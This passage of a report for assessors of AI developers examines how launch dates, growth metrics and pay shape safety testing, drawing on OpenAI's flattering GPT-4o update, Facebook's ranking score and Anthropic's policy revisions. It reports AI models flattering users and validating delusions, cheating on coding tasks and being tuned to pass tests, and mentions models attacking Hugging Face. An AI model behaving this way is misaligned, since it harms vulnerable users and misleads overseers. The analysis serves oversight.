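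Robinson objects that this method guarantees failures because OpenAI finds problems by letting them happen. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". Even a small risk adds up over many releases. If each launch carried a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one serious failure over 12 launches would be 46%.

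Gradual release works well when a failure does little harm, users notice it and the company can undo it. For example, if a chatbot invents legal citations, lawyers will complain. Gradual release works badly when a model gives real help to someone planning an attack, because that user has no reason to report the fault. It also offers no protection against harm that happens before release, as in July 2026.

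So the argument for gradual release justifies shorter tests for only some risks. A developer that relies on this argument should be able to say in advance which faults it is willing to discover after customers start using the product.

### Records to request

An assessor should begin with the planned and actual test days for every launch in the past two years. The plan should be the first version, because later versions may already contain the cuts. This is what the figures might look like for four models from Heron's developer:

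| Model | Training overrun (days) | Test days planned | Actual test days | Days the launch moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egret | 4 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| Finch | 9 | 21 | 12 | 0 |
| Heron | 10 | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Ibis | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Over the first three models, training overran by 23 days. Testing was shortened by 22 days to compensate, and no launch was delayed. Ibis's testers got every day in their plan, but that plan was based on the number of days Heron's testers actually got. A report to the board on the share of planned test days delivered would therefore show 100% for Ibis and make it look like an improvement, even though its planned test period was the shortest in the table.

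It also helps to know when the company told outsiders about each launch. If it announced the date before testing began, the testers knew that moving the launch would embarrass the company.

Next, the assessor should ask for every change to the model between the last full test and the release. Developers often keep improving a model during testing, and some of those changes fix faults that the tests found. For each change, the record should show which tests the team repeated. If a team tests a model for 21 days and then retrains part of it in the last week, the company may have learned little about the version that customers get.

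Waivers are written permissions to skip or shorten a required step. The useful details are who asked for each one, who signed it, what reason they gave and whether the team did the missing work later. A developer with no waivers may be very strict, or its rules may be so loose that nobody needs one. Heron's testers lost ten days without a waiver because the framework set no minimum testing time. When there is no waiver, the assessor has to look for the decision in emails and meeting notes, as the New York Times' reporters did.

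Finally, the assessor should list every launch the company moved, with the reason. OpenAI could list at least one launch it stopped for safety reasons, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026. The list should also include delays unrelated to safety. If a developer has postponed launches because of a slow website or a competitor's announcement, but never because of a test result, it can't plausibly say that its dates can't be moved.

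A short list of launches with no delays is weak evidence that launch dates are cutting safety review short. If one launch in ten deserves a delay, a developer that judges every case correctly still has a 28% chance of no delays in 12 launches. That chance falls to about 4% over 30 launches, so if none of the 30 was delayed, the assessor can reasonably ask what test result would make the company delay a launch.

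## Checking whether team metrics outweigh safety warnings

Testers who have enough time to find a problem may still fail to stop a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, although some of the company's testers had thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI gave more weight to a trial in which users had liked the new version. The company published two accounts of what happened, and reporters later interviewed many of the people involved, so outsiders know more about this decision than about almost any other launch dispute at an AI developer.

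### Why the number tends to win

Suppose Heron's head of product wants to release an update, but a tester thinks it encourages lonely people to depend on the chatbot. He has a chart that shows 1% more people coming back each day. It updates every morning, and his team gets the credit when it rises. The tester's evidence is a dozen conversations that worried her. If she is right, the harm will show up months later in support emails, hospital records or a lawsuit, and nobody will add it to his chart.

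The multitask problem explains why his team would neglect work that the chart doesn't measure. The chart also matters in a launch dispute, because it looks like the strongest evidence available.

A team that judges its product by daily use will count its heaviest users among its best results, even if the product is harming them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in 2024 and followed another 981 people for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Heavy use may not have caused their troubles, since unhappy people may chat more.

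### The flattering update

OpenAI regularly retrains the models behind ChatGPT to produce more of the kinds of responses that several reward signals rate highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check.

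The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who chat with each model before launch said the new version's behavior "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no test for it.

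The company therefore had to decide whether good metrics outweighed a few people's unease. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which it now calls the wrong decision.

The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. People quickly complained that the model's praise was absurd, and OpenAI also found that it was validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

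OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It didn't mention the expert testers, so a reader would have taken the episode for a training mistake. The programmer Simon Willison, who had criticized that post as "relatively thin", welcomed the second one, which came out on 2 May and disclosed the warning (Willison, 2025). An assessor investigating a lapse should look beyond the developer's first explanation and check whether anyone objected before the launch.

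The decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and about 30% of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has only about a 23% chance of being bad (0.08 out of 0.35), so most such warnings would be false alarms. But a 23% chance is a good reason to spend another week finding out what the testers have noticed. OpenAI's account leaves out that option and describes the choice as launching or withholding.

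OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This promise to put warnings ahead of metrics is unusually direct, but it doesn't specify who decides or how many testers must have concerns to block a launch. If two out of eight testers felt that the next update was off, OpenAI could still launch it and truthfully say that it had weighed their opinion.

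### What the employees remembered

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their account makes the warning sound stronger. Engineers had built many candidate updates, and one, later known as HH, did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's own account mentions "usage patterns" only in a general list of what A/B tests measure.

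The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. According to three employees, the team created an internal Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the people who approved the launch. The date of the channel's first message and its list of members would largely settle the question.

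When OpenAI rolled back the update, it again put measured improvements ahead of a known fault, within days of being publicly embarrassed by that fault. It went back to GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering. Sam Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been "too sycophant-y and annoying". But GG was better at math, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to give up those gains.

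Some staff had also objected to the training method earlier. A Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses. People who worked on the model said engineers kept relying on such signals for later updates, even though some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

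OpenAI had used user approval both to train the model and to check it. The good A/B result was therefore poor evidence that the update was fine, because a model that had learned to please people would pass that test whether or not it was good for them. A restaurant that judges its cooks by customer ratings may also find them adding too much sugar, but most businesses don't automatically tune their products against millions of ratings.

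### A harm too rare for the test

Suppose an update harms one user in 10,000. A test on 100,000 people would harm about ten of them, and nobody would notice unless someone was counting the harms. The same update would harm about 120,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but they did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Later that year, the company estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it is still unclear how much AI contributes.

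These background cases make a rare harm hard to detect, even for a company that counts cases. Suppose 100,000 people use the old version and another 100,000 use the new one. The new version raises the share who return the next day from 50% to 51% and causes one additional crisis per 10,000 users.

| | Old version | New version | Chance of a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
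| People who return the next day | 50,000 | 51,000 | Over 99% |
| People with signs of psychosis or mania | 70 | 80 | About 13% |

The test will almost certainly show the product team's gain but not the harm the safety team is trying to prove. To have an 80% chance of detecting that harm, the company would need to test each version on about 1.2 million people. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so it could have run a test of that size. It might also have needed to run the test for longer, because some people's troubles developed over weeks of conversation.

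A cheaper method is to write 1,000 conversations in which a simulated user shows signs of delusion, which is rare in ordinary use, and run them on both versions. If the old model encourages the delusion in 10% of them and the new one in 20%, the difference between 100 and 200 cases is easy to detect. The conversations have to be long, though. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped evaluate the later model GPT-5, found it much better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

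The Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The HH update was available for only a few days, so it alone can't explain most of these cases, but GG and related versions were in use for months.

### ChatGPT's growth targets since then

OpenAI designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less agreeable. Users complained that it was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

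In the same month, OpenAI reported that it had cut GPT-5's unsatisfactory responses on mental health by 65%, so it was working on safety and growth at once. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a fair reason to measure the return rate, but in April people also came back to be flattered, and the rate can't show whether they returned for usefulness or flattery.

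In December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He gave the example of topping LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for one of two anonymous models' answers. Signals of this type had contributed to the trouble in April. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects, and OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence and that it balances this feedback with expert review.

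OpenAI then missed its main growth target. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had not reached its planned one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Altman told employees that it was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder. At that rate it would have grown from 800 million users in January to a billion by April, but it reached a billion around the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the result of the 5% goal, although it has reported record numbers of daily and weekly users.

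On 3 December 2026 OpenAI changed its most important metric. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) cites a memo, seen by Bloomberg, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to aim for "time-discounted revenue" instead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. He also told them to plan around six months rather than two years. OpenAI still intends to add users and make some long-term bets.

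It isn't clear whether this makes flattery more or less tempting. A company that buys ChatGPT for its accountants wants correct answers, and OpenAI's business sales are growing fast. But some of the people most attached to GPT-4o were paying subscribers. Revenue also leaves out costs. An update that brings in $50 million this quarter and leads to a $60 million legal settlement in 2029 would count as a success by this metric, even if future costs weren't discounted. An assessor at OpenAI should therefore check whether teams are answerable under the new targets for harm that appears after the six months end.

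### Facebook's score and Meta's ranking

Facebook had a similar problem years earlier. In 2018 it began ranking posts by a score called "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for likes, comments and shares. An emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who gave thousands of internal documents to regulators and journalists in 2021, said the score also affected employees' bonuses.

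The documents show that staff warned that the score favored angry and misleading posts. In April 2020 they proposed to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that Facebook stop boosting posts that it expected long chains of people to share. According to an employee's notes of the meeting, Facebook would not make the change more widely if there was "a material tradeoff" with the score. Zuckerberg later called it illogical to think that Facebook deliberately promoted anger, since advertisers dislike anger. He also said he had adopted the score knowing that people would spend less time on the site.

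He may well have been sincere. The score was supposed to be the healthy alternative to counting hours, so a better metric may not solve the problem. The angry face is a more encouraging case. When Facebook reduced its weight to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before. People had argued for years about a tradeoff that turned out to be very small, and they could have learned this much earlier by running a trial.

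The comparison with OpenAI is limited because no public evidence ties the bonuses of ChatGPT's product team to daily users. Even so, the metric outweighed safety warnings in April 2025. Bonuses may have made matters worse at Facebook, but the OpenAI case suggests that removing them would not have been enough.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, came second on the LM Arena leaderboard. The version that the public could download later ranked about 32nd. Meta had disclosed the tuning, though not prominently, and said that it experiments with many variants. Nobody has shown that this harmed anyone, and the Llama team's targets aren't public. Still, a director who saw only the second-place ranking would have been badly mistaken about what the company was releasing.

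### Pairing a target with a limit

Andrew Grove, a longtime head of the chip maker Intel, advised managers to pair each measure with another that would reveal its side effects. A developer can pair a team metric with a safety limit in the same way. For example, a team may raise daily users by 5% as long as the update doesn't increase signs of crisis or dependence by more than a stated amount.

A limit on additional crises is safer than a deduction from the team's score, because growth can offset a deduction. Suppose a team earns one point for each additional 1% of daily users and loses two points for each additional crisis per 10,000 users. An update that adds 5% and causes two additional crises per 10,000 would still earn the team a net one point. With 1.2 billion users, those crises would affect 240,000 people. A limit of half an additional crisis per 10,000 would block the update regardless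 of growth.

It is also safer to count affected people than to track the share of conversations that show signs of crisis, because that share can fall while more people are in trouble. Suppose 1,000 of a million daily conversations show such signs. An update then adds half a million short, harmless chats and 200 more crisis conversations. The share falls from 0.1% to 0.08%, although the number of crisis conversations has risen to 1,200.

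The limit also needs a rule for uncertain results. In the test with 70 and 80 cases, a company that launches unless the increase is statistically significant would release the harmful update about seven times out of eight. The company should instead require a test large enough to rule out an increase above the limit, or use simulated conversations when such a test would expose too many people to the update.

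This is what the pairs might look like at Heron's developer:

| Team | Team metric | Paired safety limit | Who measures the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Daily users | No more than 0.5 additional crises per 10,000 users | Safety researchers |
| Training | Score on a coding benchmark | No increase in cheating on coding tasks | Evaluation team |
| Evaluation | Share of tests finished on schedule | At least 80% of deliberately planted faults found | Outside testers |

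People should not measure whether they are staying within their own limits, because a head of product who needs another 0.2% by Friday will find plausible reasons to reclassify a few borderline cases.

### What to ask for

An assessor should ask for every team's current targets, including those outside the formal performance system, which a request for "performance criteria" might miss. For example, OpenAI's 5% goal was in a memo linked from a Slack message, and its daily-user figures appeared on internal dashboards and in staff meetings.

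For each target, the assessor then asks whether it has a paired limit and whether breaching that limit can stop a launch. Companies often measure a problem without using the results to decide anything. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that its launch-blocking safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, while it had used its tests for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception more "to track overall progress". A board member who saw a deception score in a report could easily have assumed that a bad one would delay the model.

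The most useful record is a list of disputes in which the metric favored one choice and a safety warning favored the other, with the outcome and what the company gave up. If the safety limit has never changed a decision, it may be too loose to matter. But decisions in favor of safety are weak evidence if the company gave up little or nothing. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from attached users, who by the company's figures were only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, though it would be several times as many if ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, as the Times reported. Either way, the loss hardly affected growth, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to retire an old model.

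The release of GPT-5 is a better example, because OpenAI put up with complaints from many users in exchange for a safer model. It later partly gave way and restored GPT-4o. Because companies can backtrack like this, the assessor should follow each dispute for at least a year. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over Replika, an app that used its technology to create chatbot companions, and some warned that users could become emotionally dependent. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, it announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

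### When safety teams have targets too

Safety teams need to show that they are doing their work, and a number can help them get staff and computing power. But their metrics distort effort just as other teams' metrics do. Suppose one evaluation team completes 40 tests and finds two of ten planted faults, while another completes 12 tests and finds seven. The first team would score more than three times as high on tests completed, even though it found fewer faults.

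A safety score can also become a training target. OpenAI rightly added sycophancy tests to its launch process after April 2025. But if the training team can see the test questions and needs a passing score to launch, it has a reason to fix the model's answers to those questions first. The model may stop praising bad business ideas but still agree with bad medical ones. The evaluation team can reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly.

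OpenAI's 65% improvement on mental health should also be read with care, because it is based on how often responses fall short of the company's own detailed guide. The result depends on whether the guide is right and on which conversations the testers chose. An assessor could ask outside clinicians to grade a fresh sample without telling them which model wrote which answer.

Judging evaluators by the faults they miss seems better, since the company cares most about those, but it should also record false alarms. Otherwise, an evaluator could avoid ever missing a fault by objecting to every update, and her colleagues would soon ignore her. The company should forgive many false alarms, because a warning can be worth checking even when it is probably wrong.

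## Telling incentives apart from other causes

OpenAI paid its staff heavily in shares, set GPT-4o's launch date before the tests, and tracked how often people came back to ChatGPT. None of this proves that anyone neglected safety work because of what they stood to gain. People also hurry because a competitor is close, because they think the world is safer if their company leads, or because they don't know a test is inadequate. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a new bonus plan will change little if the old one wasn't affecting decisions.

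### What would count as proof

One good test is to compare people in the same company who face the same decision under different rewards. If staff who hold shares approve launches that equally expert colleagues without shares would delay, the shares are a plausible cause. But people choose their jobs, which makes this comparison less reliable. A head of product may be less cautious than an evaluation lead because the company rewards him for launches, or because cautious people apply to be evaluators.

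There is almost no public evidence of this kind. The closest thing to a comparison is Altman, who reportedly owned no OpenAI shares, but he is one person, and the people around him did own shares.

A second test is whether behavior changes when rewards change. Suppose Heron's developer abolishes its launch bonus in July 2026 for half its teams, which it picks by lot, and in January for the rest. It then counts the launch reviews in which someone asked for more testing:

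| Teams | Reviews with a request, January–June | Reviews with a request, July–December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus ended in July | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Bonus continued until January | 10% | 18% | +8 points |

Requests rose by 15 points among teams on the new pay plan, but they also rose by eight points among teams that still had the bonus, perhaps because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that July and alarmed staff. The pay plan therefore probably accounts for about seven points. Without the second group for comparison, the company would credit the plan with all 15.

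No AI developer seems to have published such a comparison, though some have changed how they reward staff in ways that would allow a rougher one. OpenAI dropped its waiting period for vesting in December 2025, so an assessor with access could check whether new employees objected to launches more often after the change.

The third test is whether people gave the reward as their reason at the time. The best public record is the email exchange in which OpenAI executives reportedly gave the launch schedule as their reason for pressing on with tests. It doesn't show why the schedule mattered to them. They could have been thinking of their shares, a competitor or a promise to customers. People rarely mention their bonuses in emails about such decisions, so the lack of such messages doesn't rule out the bonus as a cause.

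### How far to trust insiders

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked at these companies. Resignation statements are signed, and the writers have often given up money or a career to make them. But people who resign can explain their own decisions better than other people's. Jan Leike and David Robinson both described a general culture more than particular choices.

Leaked messages have the advantage of being written without hindsight. But the leaker chooses which ones reporters see, and a thread may leave out the meeting where people made the decision.

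Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but they can still be repeating what others told them. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified in *Musk v. OpenAI* about the memo he had sent the board before it fired Sam Altman, and said that most of its screenshots had come from Mira Murati. Elon Musk's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission as a nonprofit, so the lawyers also had little reason to ask what an evaluator's promotion depended on.

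A company's own review can draw on every log and message, but the company decides what to publish. For example, OpenAI's first account of the ChatGPT update that flattered users left out its testers' unease.

Anonymous interviews protect people who would otherwise keep quiet, but they hide how typical those people are. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. There would be about 26 sources if 2% of them had this fear and a quarter of those talked to reporters, or if half of them had it and 1% of those talked. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how common the fear is from the number of sources.

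The fear is also a prediction about what executives will do rather than an observation of what they have done. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

These selection effects work in both directions. Unhappy people are more likely to talk, and reporters usually investigate after something has gone wrong, so launches where staff resisted the pressure rarely make the news. This exaggerates the influence of rewards. But unvested shares also keep people quiet, and people don't think to report shortcuts they have come to regard as normal, which hides some of that influence. People also often misjudge their own motives. A head of product who says his shares had no effect on his judgment may be sincere but wrong.

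It isn't possible to say which bias is larger. An assessor inside a company can reduce both by choosing launches at random and interviewing everyone who took part, including those who thought the tests were fine.

### What the interview research found

Academic researchers have at least asked the same questions at many companies, including ones with no scandal. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019. All did some work on "responsible AI", a broad term that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Most said that individual and team incentives didn't match their organization's stated mission.

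The interviewees' accounts fit Kerr's observation about rewards fairly well. They most often said that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and one said that many such volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. Some volunteers risked their careers by investigating possible bias in models about to launch. Others complained that their companies rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not a problem needed one.

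Rakova and colleagues interviewed only people who worked on responsible AI, and found some of them through earlier interviewees' recommendations. Specialists often think their employer undervalues their specialty. A product manager who had turned down one of their requests might have given a good reason. The interviews also predate ChatGPT and were more about unfair algorithms than dangerous capabilities.

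*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies that had appeared by August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. In many of the studies, staff met resistance from leaders when this work would cost money or delay a launch.

More than 120 of the studies also found that people lacked the knowledge or training to do the work well. There were 161 studies in total, so at least 81 must have reported both problems, which makes the two hard to separate. A company that doesn't value safety work won't train people for it, and people who don't understand the work will struggle to convince anyone that it deserves more time.

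The review also shows that little of this research can identify causes. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. The closest the research comes to showing the effect of a change in rewards is in studies of documentation. Before about 2022, employees rarely had any incentive to document their models' risks, and many didn't. Later studies found that some companies had begun to judge staff partly on good documentation, and that this kept people working on it even though it was tedious. The same years also brought new regulations, better tools and much more awareness of the subject, so the change in incentives can't explain all of the increase in documentation.

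Deng and colleagues found that startups gave responsible-AI work even less support than large companies did. The explanation given in the underlying studies is fast development and the struggle to survive. But startups also tend to pay more heavily in shares, which could explain the finding equally well.

### Competition and the wish to lead

A developer could pay everyone a flat salary and still rush its launches, because customers and researchers might leave for a faster company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". At OpenAI, the head of ChatGPT cited competitive pressure when he told staff about growth goals.

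Competition and personal rewards usually act together. Heron's launch date is in April because a competitor may launch in May, and the head of product wants to beat the competitor partly because his review depends on daily users. An assessor could separate the two by looking at products that have no close competitor. If the company cuts testing on those products just as often, competition is a poor explanation. The assessor could also check whether everyone presses for the same early date regardless of their own targets, which would make personal rewards the weaker explanation.

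Some leaders also believe it is safer for their company to be ahead. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company can move others towards better practices by example, and that this works best when the company is ahead. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts rough numbers on the belief. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if your company builds the most advanced AI quickly, and 60% if someone else does. Suppose also that a safety delay would raise your 80% to 85% but carry a 30% chance of losing the lead. The overall chance of a good outcome with the delay is 77.5% (0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 60%), below the 80% without it. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below 20%.

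Someone who accepts these numbers could cut a test short in good conscience, even if they owned no shares in the company. The 80% is the weak point. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement. If he is right, a company that hurries has a much lower chance of success than it thinks, which weakens the argument for staying ahead.

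The belief that the company should race is hard to tell apart from self-interest because acting on it makes the people who hold it rich. People who doubt it are less likely to join the company and more likely to leave, as Jacob Coxon did, so one would expect the remaining staff to agree sincerely whether or not the belief is true. Their behavior when the belief costs them money would be more informative. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. An assessor should ask for a list of those occasions and how much Anthropic gave up each time.

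### When nobody knows what the test means

Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for weakened safety commitments than critics of the industry usually allow. Anthropic's announcement of its revised safety framework (Anthropic, 2026) describes how hard it is to decide whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

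No bonus plan would have made that trial conclusive. The survey of product managers also suggests that incentives are not the only cause, since product managers complained more often about unclear standards than about missing incentives.

Ignorance doesn't explain every lapse, though. GPT-4o's testers knew that their schedule was tight, and the two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives identified the gap in monitoring before it did any harm. A simple check is to find out what happened after someone explained the problem. Suppose Heron's team learns that three attempts per task are too few. If it makes ten next time, it probably didn't know before, but if it makes three again, the lapse has a cause other than ignorance.

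Companies also decide how much to spend on learning about their models' risks. If a developer funds forty people to improve its coding score and two to improve its biology tests, its ignorance of biological risks is partly a result of that choice.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Sometimes a company's leaders change a commitment before any employee falls short of it. Anthropic did this on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

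The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this promise was always weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

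Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment. It kept Anthropic's existing safeguards but turned some of the harder future ones, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks. The next threshold for AI that does AI research is now much higher. In return, the company committed to publishing a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

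Anthropic gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

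The best argument for the revision is that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that nobody will keep. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came round to this view, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also report the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since this could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The whole company therefore faced the same temptation as an evaluation lead with a borderline score. Making the consequences of an honest answer less severe should make honest answers more likely.

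Pay and promotion among ordinary staff explain very little here, because Anthropic's leaders could have rewritten the policy even with a perfect system of bonuses and reviews. We can't tell from the public record whether the leaders' own shares influenced them, because their stated reasons and their financial interests both favored the change. The trustees who can elect most of Anthropic's board have no financial stake in the company, so if they examined the change independently and supported it, that would be decent evidence that money wasn't the main reason.

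Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May, so four versions took effect in about three months. Before judging whether a decision broke a promise, an assessor has to check which version was in force at the time.

### The six-week delay

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reported the announcement on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

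Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after listing its shares, when its employees couldn't yet sell most of theirs. This counts against the view that equity decides everything. A skeptic could answer that the company waited to announce the delay until it had sold its shares to the public. Knowing when the company decided on the delay, and what investors knew at the time, would help settle this.

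Lifland reports that, in his group's model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using each new model for research. If the company kept this up, it would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

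Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since they are measuring different things. A six-week delay may lose Anthropic customers even if it barely delays dangerous AI. The commercial cost matters more as evidence about motives, and nobody outside the company knows how large it was. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Embedded assessors could check this by comparing the October schedule with how Anthropic actually used its chips.

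*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) shows that companies also stop AI projects for many reasons unrelated to ethics, including cost, technical trouble and changed priorities. Caution can be good for business, too. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If an assessor treats a rushed launch as proof that incentives drove the decision, and a delay as proof that the company wanted a good reputation, no decision could count against the incentive explanation. The assessor should write down in advance how large a sacrifice would change their mind.

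The delay fits the competition explanation fairly well. OpenAI had already shelved one model in September and tightened its requirements, so Anthropic risked less by slowing down than it would have in February. The delay also fits Amodei's account that faster progress and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him the industry needed to slow down.

A chief executive's decision to postpone a training run is limited evidence about local decisions, because a chief executive can do so without worrying about his next performance review. An assessor would most like to know whether someone further down suggested the delay, and how that person's review went.

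## Tying pay to safety

If pay draws people away from safety work, a company can try safety-linked pay, which depends in part on safety results or on following safety procedures. Oil companies, drillers, aircraft makers and banks have tried versions of it, with mixed results. No AI developer appears to have published a plan that makes anyone's pay depend on the safety of its models. Microsoft, which trains some of its own AI models, comes closest, but it ties pay to cybersecurity.

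### Four designs

A company can base part of the bonus, say 10%, on safety and the rest on revenue and other targets. It can pay no bonuses at all unless a required safety step is complete. It can pay the bonus years later (deferral) and take it back if the work turns out to have caused harm (clawback). Or it can leave bonuses unchanged and use cash instead of shares to pay the people who judge risk.

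| Design | Who it usually covers | What the company measures | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of the bonus | Executives, or all staff through a company-wide score | A safety score or the board's opinion | Pick an easy score, or stop reporting incidents |
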